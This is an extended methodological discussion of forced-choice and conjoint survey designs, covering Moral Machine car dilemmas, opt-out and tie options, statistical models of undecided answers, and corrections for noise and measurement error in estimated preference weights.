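Awad and colleagues also objected to the wording, observing that one could describe equal treatment just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. The second study used wording that they placed somewhere between the two descriptions, and the share of "equal" answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples, since Bigman and Gray recruited them from different online panels and only the first included Britons. Wording can hardly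 explain the result for gender, where the share fell by about 5 points and stayed above 90%.

The most substantial new evidence in the reply came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each attribute. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant both lives counted equally. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, producing 585,531 sets of answers.

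For species, number of lives, age and lawful crossing, the answers remained clearly lopsided and the midpoint was not the most common answer. For gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, the midpoint was the most common. Awad and colleagues took this as confirmation that these preferences were weak. They found a clear conflict only for social status, where visitors had favored high-status characters in the scenes but set the slider to equality. They suggested that the scenes had revealed an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

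However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the 13 decisions just made, rather than at the midpoint. Paulo and colleagues object that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Someone who had repeatedly saved children would find the age slider near the baby and have to drag it back to the midpoint to express a belief in equality. This reluctance could explain some of the support for saving the young, and starting the sliders at random positions would help show how much.

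The two teams agree more than the exchange suggests. Both found that equality was the most common explicit answer for gender, fitness and status. For status, the Moral Machine's visitors rejected the preference that the 35-point AMCE seemed to show. The teams disagree mainly about age, where the answer depends partly on what people think equal treatment would involve.

### What "equal" tells a car to do

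In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) separate impartiality from the decision rule, which the "equal" answer had combined. *Impartiality*, in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, only requires that the victims' personal characteristics not influence the decision. A car that treats a man and a woman equally must still take some path, and the *decision rule* determines which one.

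Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. A rule of random choice gives each a 50% chance of dying, while a rule of staying on course means the woman dies. Both rules are impartial because they ignore gender, but many people would hesitate to call the second outcome equal treatment. If the choice is between three people and one, random choice gives everyone the same risk, but the larger group dies half the time. Few people seem to want that. Only 0.3% of Bigman and Gray's main sample wanted the car to save fewer lives, even with an "equal" answer available.

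Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman gave 102 participants nine dilemmas to find out which impartial rules people accept. Each dilemma was between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Participants could choose either person or an impartial rule, which was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. They chose the rule 68% of the time overall. They chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67%, and alternation 61%.

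How often participants chose impartiality depended on the attribute. They chose it in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but only 41% of the age dilemmas. In the other 59% of the age dilemmas, they saved the child.

Support for ignoring age fell from 77% when the answer was worded "treat equally" to 61% when it mentioned killing and 41% when it specified what the car would do. The three samples differed, and the last was small, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that many people who endorse equality between young and old do not endorse every policy that follows from it. For gender, support was 98%, 93% and 90%. The forced format therefore seems to have produced the apparent preference for cars that favor women, but there is considerable support for the claim that people want cars to favor children.

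### Tie-breakers and weights

The forced answers about gender still show which way people lean when they have to choose between two options that differ in nothing else. An attribute that works this way is a *tie-breaker*. Assigning it a weight assumes more, because a logit model applies the same weight to every pair, and that weight can offset differences in other attributes.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions. The forced answers in Bigman and Gray's study imply a weight of 1.96 for being female and ln(0.961 / 0.039) = 3.20 for being a child. If these weights add, a boy leads an elderly woman by 3.20 − 1.96 = 1.24, and 78% of people would save the boy. If gender only breaks ties, age determines the choice and the figure would be 96%, as it was in the question about age alone. Separate questions about age and gender cannot show which prediction is right, because no respondent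 has to trade one attribute against the other.

The Moral Machine's scenes come closer to such a test, since the car's course, the position of the groups and the legality of the crossing could also affect the choice. An AMCE of 12 percentage points means that respondents spared the women about 56% of the time. If gender had a true weight of 1.96 and the other attributes in each scene added or subtracted 2 at random, respondents would have spared the women in 98% of the scenes where the other attributes favored them and 49% of the rest, or 74% on average. The observed 56% fits gender as a tie-breaker better than gender as a constant weight, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different samples and questions.

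A researcher can test whether an attribute is only a tie-breaker within a single study by including some matched pairs, which differ only in that attribute, and some pairs in which it conflicts with other attributes by varying amounts. An attribute with a true weight shifts the log-odds by about the same amount in both kinds of pairs, while a tie-breaker shifts them in the matched pairs and hardly at all in the rest. When an experiment contains mostly matched pairs, an attribute that nobody would give up anything else for can receive one of the largest estimated weights.

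Tie-breakers can be useful, for example to an editor choosing between two equally good headlines. Their relevance to self-driving cars is more doubtful. Bigman and Gray point out that engineers can leave a car unable to detect gender, so nobody has to program a preference between men and women. They add that forced choices between Black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean people want racist cars.

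### Opting out and abstaining

In most other conjoint experiments, respondents who decline to choose are rejecting both options, like a voter who stays at home or a patient who refuses treatment. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show that adding an abstention option can change the size of an AMCE and even its sign. The change depends on how many respondents would rather abstain than accept a profile without the features they want, and on how those respondents rank the profiles they would reject if they could abstain.

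Allowing respondents to abstain can reverse the sign of an attribute's estimated effect. Suppose every pair contains one story about politics and one about sports. Of 100 readers, 40 like sports and would read that story. The other 60 find politics slightly less dull than sports but would read neither. If everyone must choose, politics wins by 60 to 40 and has an AMCE of 20 points. If readers may abstain, 40 choose sports and nobody chooses politics, so the AMCE of politics is minus 40 points. The forced format correctly measures which of the two stories people prefer, but an editor who used it to predict readership would commission politics stories that none of these readers would read.

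Miller and Ziegler (2022) repeated Mummolo's (2016) experiment on news choice, randomly assigning some respondents to pick one story from each pair and allowing others to pick one or abstain. In a 2024 article, they made this kind of comparison in two replicated experiments and concluded that leaving out a realistic abstention option can change the estimated AMCEs.

A Dutch health study found much less change. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) surveyed 781 people with type 2 diabetes about lifestyle programs that differed in diet plan, exercise schedule, consultation type, expected results and cost. Each patient judged nine pairs of programs twice, once with a "none" option and once without. Some patients received the forced version first, and others received the opt-out version first.

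Patients turned down both programs in 46% of the choices, and about a fifth of patients did so every time. Even so, the relative importance of the five attributes was the same in both formats. But patients significantly preferred an elaborate exercise schedule to a general one only when they could opt out, and small groups to larger ones only when they had to choose a program. The amount they appeared willing to pay for an exercise schedule also differed significantly between formats. This amount is the schedule's weight divided by the cost's weight, so modest changes in both can produce a larger change in the result.

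One plausible reason for the stability is that patients who did not want any program still agreed with the others about which features made a program better or worse. In the news example, the 60 readers had tastes opposite to those of the people who would actually read something. The same patients also answered both versions, so some may have remembered their earlier picks. Even here, the opt-out took noticeably more choices from one program than from the other in 13 of the 18 pairs.

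Veldwijk and colleagues cite research finding that when people would rather opt out but can't, some choose at random and others choose the safest or least extreme option. Random choices pull the weights toward zero. If a fifth of the judges in the accuracy example chose at random, the accurate answer's share would drop from 88% to 80% and its weight from 2 to about 1.4. Choosing the safest option instead adds weight to whatever attributes make an option look safe.

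Opting out can also mislead the analyst, because people may use it to escape a difficult or upsetting comparison even when they would accept one of the options in real life. In the Dutch study, patients with less education opted out more often, and so did those who saw the opt-out version first. The programs were no worse for these patients, and the order of the questions should not have affected their wish to take part. An analyst who took every "none" as a rejection of the programs would mistake some of the difficulty of the questionnaire for a dislike of exercise or diet plans.

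### Choosing the answer format

The right format depends on the decision that the results will inform. If people can refuse in real life, as they can with health programs, elections and news stories, a study that predicts their behavior needs a "neither" option. However, *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial based on a study of apps for quitting smoking, notes that an opt-out reveals nothing about how the respondent trades one attribute against another. At the opt-out rate in the Dutch study, 1,000 questions would yield only about 540 choices between programs.

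A *dual-response* design avoids most of this loss. Respondents first pick one of the two options, which provides data on trade-offs, and then say whether they would accept it or prefer neither. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest this design because patients seemed to learn from the forced questions, and *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends it for studies of screening. The second question would have revealed the problem in the news example, where 60 readers would have picked politics and then declined to read it.

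Respondents who believe that an attribute should not count need an answer that says so directly, which a "neither" button does not. That answer should state its consequences as plainly as the other answers do. Where some outcome is unavoidable, as in a car crash, it should also name the rule that will decide the outcome. Respondents who reject "choose at random" may accept "stay on course", and a general "treat equally" would hide that difference.

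People who cannot decide are a separate case. Many survey organizations follow advice not to offer "don't know" as an answer to questions about attitudes. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* quotes a respondent who objected to this and asked the researchers to treat one of their answers as "forced and therefore invalid". A single middle button would group this respondent with people who find the options equally good and people who want the attribute ignored. Separate buttons distinguish these groups, which matters for statistical models of undecided answers, such as those in research on kidney allocation, and for studies that offer language models a neutral option.

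Some formats let respondents express equality without a separate option for it. Conjoint researchers can ask for a rating of each profile, and equal ratings indicate that the respondent prefers neither. Treger (2025), in *Changing the lens*, observes that many studies nevertheless use or report only the forced choice. Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) propose having respondents rank several profiles, and prove that the resulting estimates are equivalent to the conventional AMCE while using the data more efficiently. But a strict ranking still forces respondents to put one of two equal profiles first, so the format needs to allow ties.

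Forced pairs are still suitable when someone must choose one of the options in practice and the researcher wants to know which. Even then, it is worth offering a random part of the sample an "equal" or "neither" answer, as Bigman and Gray did. The forced weights are easier to defend as preferences if few people use it. If most do, the researcher can still report which option respondents picked when forced to choose, but should not describe the result as what they want.

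## Estimating weights when respondents are undecided

The logit formula allows only two answers, so an analyst who offers a third must decide how to handle it. One common shortcut is to drop the undecided answers. Another is to count each as half a vote for A and half for B. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested both in a study of who should receive a donated kidney. Participants answered 15 questions comparing imaginary patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could choose either patient or answer that a coin flip should decide, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

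### Dropping, splitting and forcing

In each question, the majority patient is the one who received more votes. Over all 15 questions, the two groups voted as follows:

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |

The first two rows below show the results of applying the shortcuts to the group that could flip a coin. The last row shows the result for the group that had to choose.

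| Undecided answers | Calculation | Majority share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | 581 / 655 | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| split in half | 718.5 / 930 | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| not allowed | 751 / 900 | 83.4% | 1.62 |

Dropping undecided answers overshoots the forced result by about five percentage points, and splitting them falls short by about six. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both shortcuts with a chi-squared test (p < 0.01). The test treats all answers as independent although each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

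Dropping the undecided answers assumes that people who wanted to flip a coin would otherwise have favored the majority patient as strongly as everyone else did, by 89% to 11%. Splitting the answers evenly assumes that these people had no leaning. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the truth was in between, because about 195 of the 275 undecided answers (71%) would have had to go to the majority patient to reach 83.4%.

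McElfresh and colleagues propose a model of forced answers that includes both shortcuts as special cases. A person who is undecided but must choose does one of two things. With probability q, they answer as they do when they are decided, and otherwise they pick at random:

P(A when forced) = P(A) + P(undecided) × [q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) / 2]

Setting q to 1 gives the same result as dropping the undecided answers, and setting it to 0 the same result as splitting them. The pooled kidney votes imply a q of about 0.54. There is no reason to expect the same value in another study, so it helps to have a randomly chosen comparison group whose members must pick one of the two options.

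McElfresh and colleagues also describe a case in which drinking served as a tie-breaker. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin chose to.

### A threshold for ties

Statisticians have had models for undecided answers since the 1960s. Rao and Kupper published one in 1967 that extends the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind it: some judges cannot perceive small differences, so they declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Write d for the score difference s(A) − s(B), α for the threshold, and σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The probabilities are

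P(A) = σ(d − α)

P(B) = σ(−d − α)

P(undecided) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

An option now wins only if it leads by more than the threshold. When α = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The kidney votes provide a rough check. Of the 930 answers in the group that could flip a coin, 62.5% went to the majority patient and 8.0% to the minority patient. The first share gives d − α = 0.51 and the second gives d + α = 2.45, so d is 1.48 and α is 0.97. If a forced respondent picks whichever patient seems even slightly better, the model predicts a majority share of σ(1.48) = 81.4%. The actual share was 83.4%, so the model came closer than either shortcut, although the calculation combines 15 different questions.

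In a full analysis, d is a weighted sum of attribute differences, and the software estimates the weights and the threshold together. It looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximizing the sum of these terms over all answers:

- for a choice of A: ln σ(d − α)
- for a choice of B: ln σ(−d − α)
- for an undecided answer: ln σ(d − α) + ln σ(−d − α) + ln(exp(2α) − 1)

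Choices of A raise the estimate of d, and choices of B lower it. The term for an undecided answer is largest at d = 0, so undecided answers bring the two scores closer together. They also raise the estimate of the threshold α. Even one undecided answer rules out α = 0, because the last logarithm would then be minus infinity.

Davidson's model of 1970 has a different starting point. Its tie probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, with a number ν that sets how common ties are:

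P(A) = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(undecided) = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

In this model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is exp(d), whatever the value of ν. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that the model therefore satisfies Luce's choice axiom, the basis of the original logit formula. By contrast, the decided answers in the Rao–Kupper model do not follow a logistic curve in d, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out.

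This difference determines whether dropping the undecided answers does any harm. Take the judges from the accuracy-and-length example, for whom accuracy has a weight of 2, and let them compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one of the same length. Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equally good options tie half the time (α = ln 3 and ν = 1), and with those settings the results are:

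| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| choose the accurate answer | 71% | 53% |
| choose the inaccurate answer | 4% | 7% |
| undecided | 25% | 39% |
| accuracy weight if the analyst drops ties | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| accuracy weight if the analyst splits ties | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties is harmless if people behave as Davidson's model describes, but it inflates the weight by 40% if they behave as Rao and Kupper's model describes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option makes the weight too small under both models, but can still preserve the order of the options. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Davidson's model ranks options in a balanced design in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Splitting ties may therefore be good enough for an analyst who only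 needs a ranking.

The choice between the two models is empirical, and the threshold version does better on the kidney votes, where dropping ties overshot the forced result. But *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) observes that in both models, a tie becomes more likely as the scores get closer. Neither accounts for a person who finds two options very different and still cannot choose.

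### Other reasons for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics into competing models. Each model assigns a score to A, B and "undecided", and a person picks the answer with the highest score after random noise is added. With Gumbel noise, the probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The models differ in how they calculate the scores.

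In the *small-difference model*, people are undecided when the options are about equally good. The three scores are

A: u(A) − u(B)

B: u(B) − u(A)

undecided: λ

where u is an option's overall value and λ is a threshold.

In the *conflict model*, people are undecided unless one option is better in every respect. The scores are

A: the smallest of A's advantages over B, taken attribute by attribute

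B: the smallest of B's advantages over A

undecided: λ

where a disadvantage counts as a negative advantage. The accuracy-and-length judges show how far apart these explanations are. With λ = 1, the models predict the following shares of undecided answers:

| Pair | Small-difference model | Conflict model |
|---|---|---|
| accurate and long, or inaccurate and short | 18% | 60% |
| accurate and short, or inaccurate and long | 37% | 79% |
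| long or short, same accuracy | 55% | 63% |

Under the small-difference model, the last pair is the hardest because its answers differ only in length. Under the conflict model, the middle pair is the hardest because each answer is better in one respect.

In two other models, indecision depends on how desirable the options are. One assumes people are undecided when neither patient seems deserving enough, and the other when both seem very deserving. McElfresh and colleagues also included a counterintuitive model in which people are undecided when the difference between the patients is large.

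They tested these models on a second sample, in which each participant judged 40 pairs of patients. They fitted the models to 20 of each participant's answers and used them to predict the other 20. One group of 132 people could flip a coin, and another 132 answered the same questions without that option. The table leaves out 26 people in the first group who never flipped a coin, as well as a random-guessing model that was best for one person in the first group and six in the second.

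| Model | Best for, coin allowed (106 people) | Best for, forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| small difference | 29 | 26 |
| large difference | 11 | 31 |
| neither deserving enough | 8 | 1 |
| both very deserving | 22 | 1 |
| conflict | 0 | 2 |
| standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation fits everyone. When people could flip a coin, the small-difference model did best among the explanations, but it was the best model for only about a quarter of people. For another fifth, the best model was one in which people hesitate between two very deserving patients, which a tie threshold cannot represent. Even the model with the best typical score gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers.

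The conflict model's failure is weaker evidence against conflict than it looks. The model assumes that people can choose an option confidently only if it is better on all three attributes, and few people are that reluctant to make trade-offs. McElfresh and colleagues present it as just one possible model of conflict.

They also report that the two difference-based models beat the standard logit on forced answers. This may simply reflect the limits of their search, which kept every attribute weight between −1 and 1. In the difference-based models, the log-odds of a decided answer are twice the difference in value, so the same weights can produce steeper preferences. The models without this doubling all scored about as badly as the logit. The small-difference and large-difference models fitted the forced answers equally well although they rest on opposite assumptions about when people hesitate,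 so forced answers evidently contain little information about when people hesitate.

### Indifference and conflict

People's explanations suggest that they often feel conflicted. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans while they decided between kidney patients. In one pair, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, and the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant chose the patient with the dependent, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Two others also struggled with this pair, and each settled it by a single attribute. One used years of life and the other used time on the waiting list, so they chose different patients.

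Keswani and colleagues counted six people who expressed uncertainty about their judgments and four who changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, later searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or objecting to the choice. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs in at least two of the three comparisons. Their count is higher partly because it includes hedges such as "I guess". All three pairs were meant to be hard, so we can't infer from either count how often people hesitate over ordinary pairs.

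Flanigan and Si built a model that keeps indifference and conflict apart. In it, a person has several *priorities*, such as saving the most years of life or helping people with dependents, and each priority has a weight. The weights sum to 1. For a given pair, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately:

evidence for A = sum of weight × A's advantage, over the priorities that favor A

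evidence for B = sum of weight × B's advantage, over the priorities that favor B

It then applies two tests. If the total evidence (for A plus for B) is below a threshold, the person is *indifferent*. If the total meets the threshold but the gap between the two sides is less than a set fraction of the total, the person is in *conflict*. Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence.

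Suppose that years of life and dependents each have a weight of 0.5 and that both thresholds are 0.25. Advantages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| A's advantage in years | B's advantage in dependents | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifference |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | conflict |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | prefers A |

The Bradley–Terry score difference is zero in both of the first two rows, so a tie model treats them as the same pair. Flanigan and Si illustrate the distinction between indifference and conflict with a runaway trolley. Most people are indifferent to whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, while a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers produces conflict. The distinction also helps whoever designs the decision rule. When people are indifferent, the designer can choose on other grounds, such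 as cost, but when they are conflicted, they may find any rule troubling.

If both thresholds are zero and a case can be evaluated on each priority without knowing how other cases turn out, the model reduces to the random utility model. Flanigan and Si relaxed these two conditions one at a time.

### What forcing does to the weights

Flanigan and Si studied indecision by simulating 40 people who chose among five candidates in each decision. Each candidate had five features, and each person had a random weight for each feature. Most of these people cared mainly about one or two features. A learning program asked each person to compare pairs of candidates, choosing each new pair to be as informative as possible, and stopped when its estimates of the weights stabilized.

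The program assumed an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model whenever they were decided. When they were indifferent or in conflict (with both thresholds at 0.25), they still had to pick a candidate, and the simulation tried four ways of doing so:

- They answered as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This was the benchmark.
- They tossed a fair coin.
- They used a *lexicographic* rule, going by the most important feature that could settle the matter alone.
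- They chose the candidate who was more like themselves.

Flanigan and Si measured the weight error as the sum of the absolute errors in all five weights, which is at most 2. The error was negligible in the benchmark and between 14% and 24% of the maximum for the other three. They also calculated how much worse the program's choices were than the best available ones. They expressed the average loss as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst of the five candidates. The worst-case loss is the loss from the most unfavorable decision possible.

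| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| similarity to oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The coin tosses added noise but did not consistently favor any feature. The other two rules produced misattributed weights. Under the lexicographic rule, a habit that some of Keswani and colleagues' participants described, the program gave the most important feature 0.13 too much weight on average and overestimated it for 38 of the 40 people. When the simulated people favored candidates like themselves, the estimated weights shifted toward their own features in 35 of the 40 runs. An analyst would report this shift as a moral view about who deserves the resource.

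Average losses were small because most decisions are not close, so slightly wrong weights still lead to the right choice. An example with two features shows why the worst case is so different. Suppose the true weights are 0.70 and 0.30, and the lexicographic rule shifts the estimates to 0.83 and 0.17. One candidate is 0.21 lower than a rival on the first feature and a full point higher on the second. This candidate leads by 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.21 = 0.15 under the true weights but trails by 0.004 under the estimated ones. Choosing the rival therefore loses 15% of the largest possible difference in value between two candidates.

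Weights this far off are tolerable in a program that ranks many ordinary candidates, but not in a system whose rare mistakes are serious. The figures come from simulated people who are undecided in a particular way, with thresholds that Flanigan and Si chose to make indecision frequent but not dominant. Forcing can therefore distort weights this much, but the simulations don't establish that it usually does. The coin-toss rule, for instance, is less biased than real respondents seem to be. In the kidney study, undecided people would have had to lean 71% to 29% to explain the forced answers.

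### Using, dropping or forcing undecided answers

In a second simulation, Flanigan and Si let people say they were undecided and compared three programs for estimating the weights, each limited to 100 questions. The first used the undecided answers. The second discarded them, but those questions still counted toward the limit. The third received only forced answers, from people who resolved every difficult choice exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Real respondents are unlikely to do this, so the third program had an unusually favorable version of forced choice.

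With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

| Treatment | Weight error after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| use undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| force a choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| discard undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The program that used undecided answers needed about 25 questions to bring its weight error below 0.05. At thresholds of 0.6, discarding those answers was even worse, leaving an error of 0.62 after 100 questions. Forced choice did best only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

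An undecided answer is informative because it limits a weight from both sides. Suppose two priorities have weights w and 1 − w, and option A is better by one point on the first while option B is better by one point on the second. Ignoring noise, a forced choice of A shows only that w is at least 0.5. If the person reports being undecided whenever the options' weighted scores differ by less than 0.25, an undecided answer shows that w is between 0.375 and 0.625, half as wide a range. Discarding undecided answers loses this information and biases the remaining data toward pairs about which the person felt strongly.

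Separate buttons for indifference and conflict hardly improved the estimates over a single "undecided" button. A researcher who only wants the weights can therefore use one button, though two are better for finding out where people feel torn. The weight estimates were also almost as good when the program estimated the thresholds too.

Flanigan and Si add two cautions. Their simulated people report indecision accurately apart from some noise, while real people may press "undecided" to save effort. The program also chose its own questions, so the gain may be smaller in a survey with random pairs. The response model is a third reason for caution, because its noise affects only choices between A and B. Simulated people report indifference without error, so each report gives the program an exact limit on the weights, which no human respondent could provide. The direction of the result is plausible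 and agrees with Rao and Kupper's complaint that a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers, but the size of the advantage still needs to be tested with people.

A sensible approach is to keep the undecided answers, fit a model with a threshold, and report how the weights change if those answers are dropped or split instead. The reason for the indecision matters less if the conclusions hold under all three treatments. Otherwise, the researcher needs to find out why people were undecided before interpreting the weights.

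### Priorities about the whole pattern of decisions

The other condition that Flanigan and Si relaxed causes a problem that an "undecided" button cannot solve. Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, such as spreading benefits evenly or having a rule treat similar people alike. A person with such a priority cannot judge one case without knowing what happens in the others.

Their example has two recipients, called Ann and Ben here, and two goods to hand out, one at a time. There are four possible rules. An egalitarian assigns a value of 1 to the two rules that give each person one good, and 0 to the two that give one person both.

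When the egalitarian is asked who should get the first good, egalitarianism provides no reason to name either person. Giving it to Ann is better by 1 if Ben gets the second good, and giving it to Ben is better by 1 if Ann gets the second. The question doesn't mention the second good, so these two considerations cancel. The same is true of the question about the second good.

Suppose this person also has a mild preference for family, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for equality, and Ann is a relative. The family preference favors Ann regardless of what happens to the other good. It is therefore the only priority that affects the answers, and the analyst concludes that the person cares only about family.

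| Rule | Equality | Family | True value (0.9 × equality + 0.1 × family) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| both to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| both to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that follows the inferred weights gives both goods to Ann. This rule is worth 0.10 to a person who could have had 0.95.

More answers would not help. With a weight of only 0.1, family preference produces small score differences, so the person's answers look noisy. Someone who cares only about family but makes more errors would give the same answers in the same proportions. The fitted model therefore matches the data perfectly while missing nine-tenths of what the person values. Flanigan and Si prove that, for any priority that cancels in this way, single comparisons are compatible with every weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

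The exact cancellation depends on the example being symmetrical and the respondent considering both possibilities for the other good equally. A respondent who silently assumes that Ann has already received something would name Ben. In less symmetrical cases, the priority does affect the answers, but the analyst may misread its effect. Suppose a person wants Ann to get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%. With two goods, one each is the closest match. Flanigan and Si measure the mismatch by squaring the gap between each person's actual and intended share. On this measure, giving the first good to Ann rather than Ben reduces the mismatch by 0.60 if Ben gets the second, and increases it by 0.40 if Ann gets it. A person who considers both possibilities equally therefore favors Ann in each question, and an analyst who takes the answers at face value infers a rule that gives Ann everything.

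The remedy is to ask about the pattern directly. A single question offering "one good each" or "both to Ann" would identify the egalitarian. This works for two goods, but 20 such decisions allow more than a million rules, far too many to compare in pairs. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in their own words how a rule should behave, translating the descriptions into formulas, and using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet tried this with respondents, and the translation may introduce errors because "spread the benefits evenly" can mean several different things. If a priority cancels completely, the comparisons would still have to include whole allocations, because its weight cannot be estimated from questions about one case at a time, even with a correct formula.

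## Separating weights from errors and shortcuts in answering

People with a clear preference can still misread a profile, click the wrong button or skip half the text. These mistakes and shortcuts change the estimated weights even when the pairs are well designed and respondents can say they are undecided.

### Weights and the size of the noise

A logit model measures scores in units of noise. If the scores of two options differ by d and a judge's noise has k times the standard spread, the judge picks the higher-scoring option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/k)). The choices reveal only d/k, so strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise.

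Two hypothetical groups of judges have the same weights as in the accuracy-and-length example. One group is careful, and the other is in a hurry and has twice as much noise in its choices.

| | Careful judges | Hurried judges |
|---|---|---|
| accurate beats inaccurate, same length | 88% | 73% |
| long beats short, same accuracy | 62% | 56% |
| estimated accuracy weight | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| estimated length weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |
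| accuracy weight divided by length weight | 4 | 4 |
| AMCE of accuracy, all levels equally likely | 37.6 points | 23.0 points |

An analyst who compared the weights directly would wrongly conclude that careful judges care twice as much about accuracy. The ratio between the two weights is the same in both groups, because noise shrinks every weight by the same factor. Comparing average marginal component effects (AMCEs) has the same problem, since noise pulls all choice shares toward 50%.

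Swait and Louviere described a test for this in 1993. The analyst fits three models:

1. separate weights for each group
2. one set of weights for both groups
3. one set of weights for both groups, plus a multiplier that scales all the weights up or down in one group.

Twice the difference in log-likelihood between two models measures how much worse the simpler one fits. If each group judged 500 pairs of each kind and the shares were exactly those in the table, this statistic would be about 40 for the second model against the first. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 5.99, so the analyst would reject identical weights. For the third model the statistic would be zero, which means a difference in noise is enough to explain the shares.

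Passing the test is weak evidence that two groups share the same values. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people who chose between options with four attributes. One group cared about all four, while the other chose more noisily and placed no value on two of them. The test rejected identical weights (24.2 against a threshold of 9.5) but accepted that the weights differed only by a multiplier of 0.32 (0.02 against 7.8). In a real survey about protecting marine birds, they singled out 68 people who seemed to choose at random, and the test accepted that these people had the same values as the other 250. This can happen because a multiplier close to zero makes any set of weights produce nearly random choices. They advise researchers to report the rescaled weights and their significance for each group, which would have shown that the second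 simulated group had no detectable interest in two of the attributes.

The question also matters when comparing individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument by researchers that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes comes from some consumers choosing more randomly than others.

### Correcting for inconsistent answers

Another approach is to measure how often people contradict themselves. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, assume that each respondent prefers one profile in every pair but sometimes reports the other one. They call this *swapping error*. Let p be the share of respondents who truly prefer a profile and t the probability of a swap. Then

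observed share = p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × t = t + (1 − 2t) × p.

An AMCE is the difference between two such shares. The t at the front cancels, which leaves

observed AMCE = (1 − 2t) × true AMCE.

To estimate t, the researcher asks the same question twice. The two answers agree if both are correct or both are swapped, so the rate of self-agreement is

r = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t).

Since (1 − 2t)² = 1 − 4t(1 − t) = 2r − 1, the shrinkage factor is simply

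1 − 2t = √(2r − 1).

If people give the same answer to a repeated question 75% of the time, the error rate t is 0.146, which Clayton and colleagues round to 15%, and the factor is √0.5 = 0.707. Every AMCE is then 29% too small, so a true effect of 20 points appears as 14. Dividing the observed effect by 0.707 recovers the true one.

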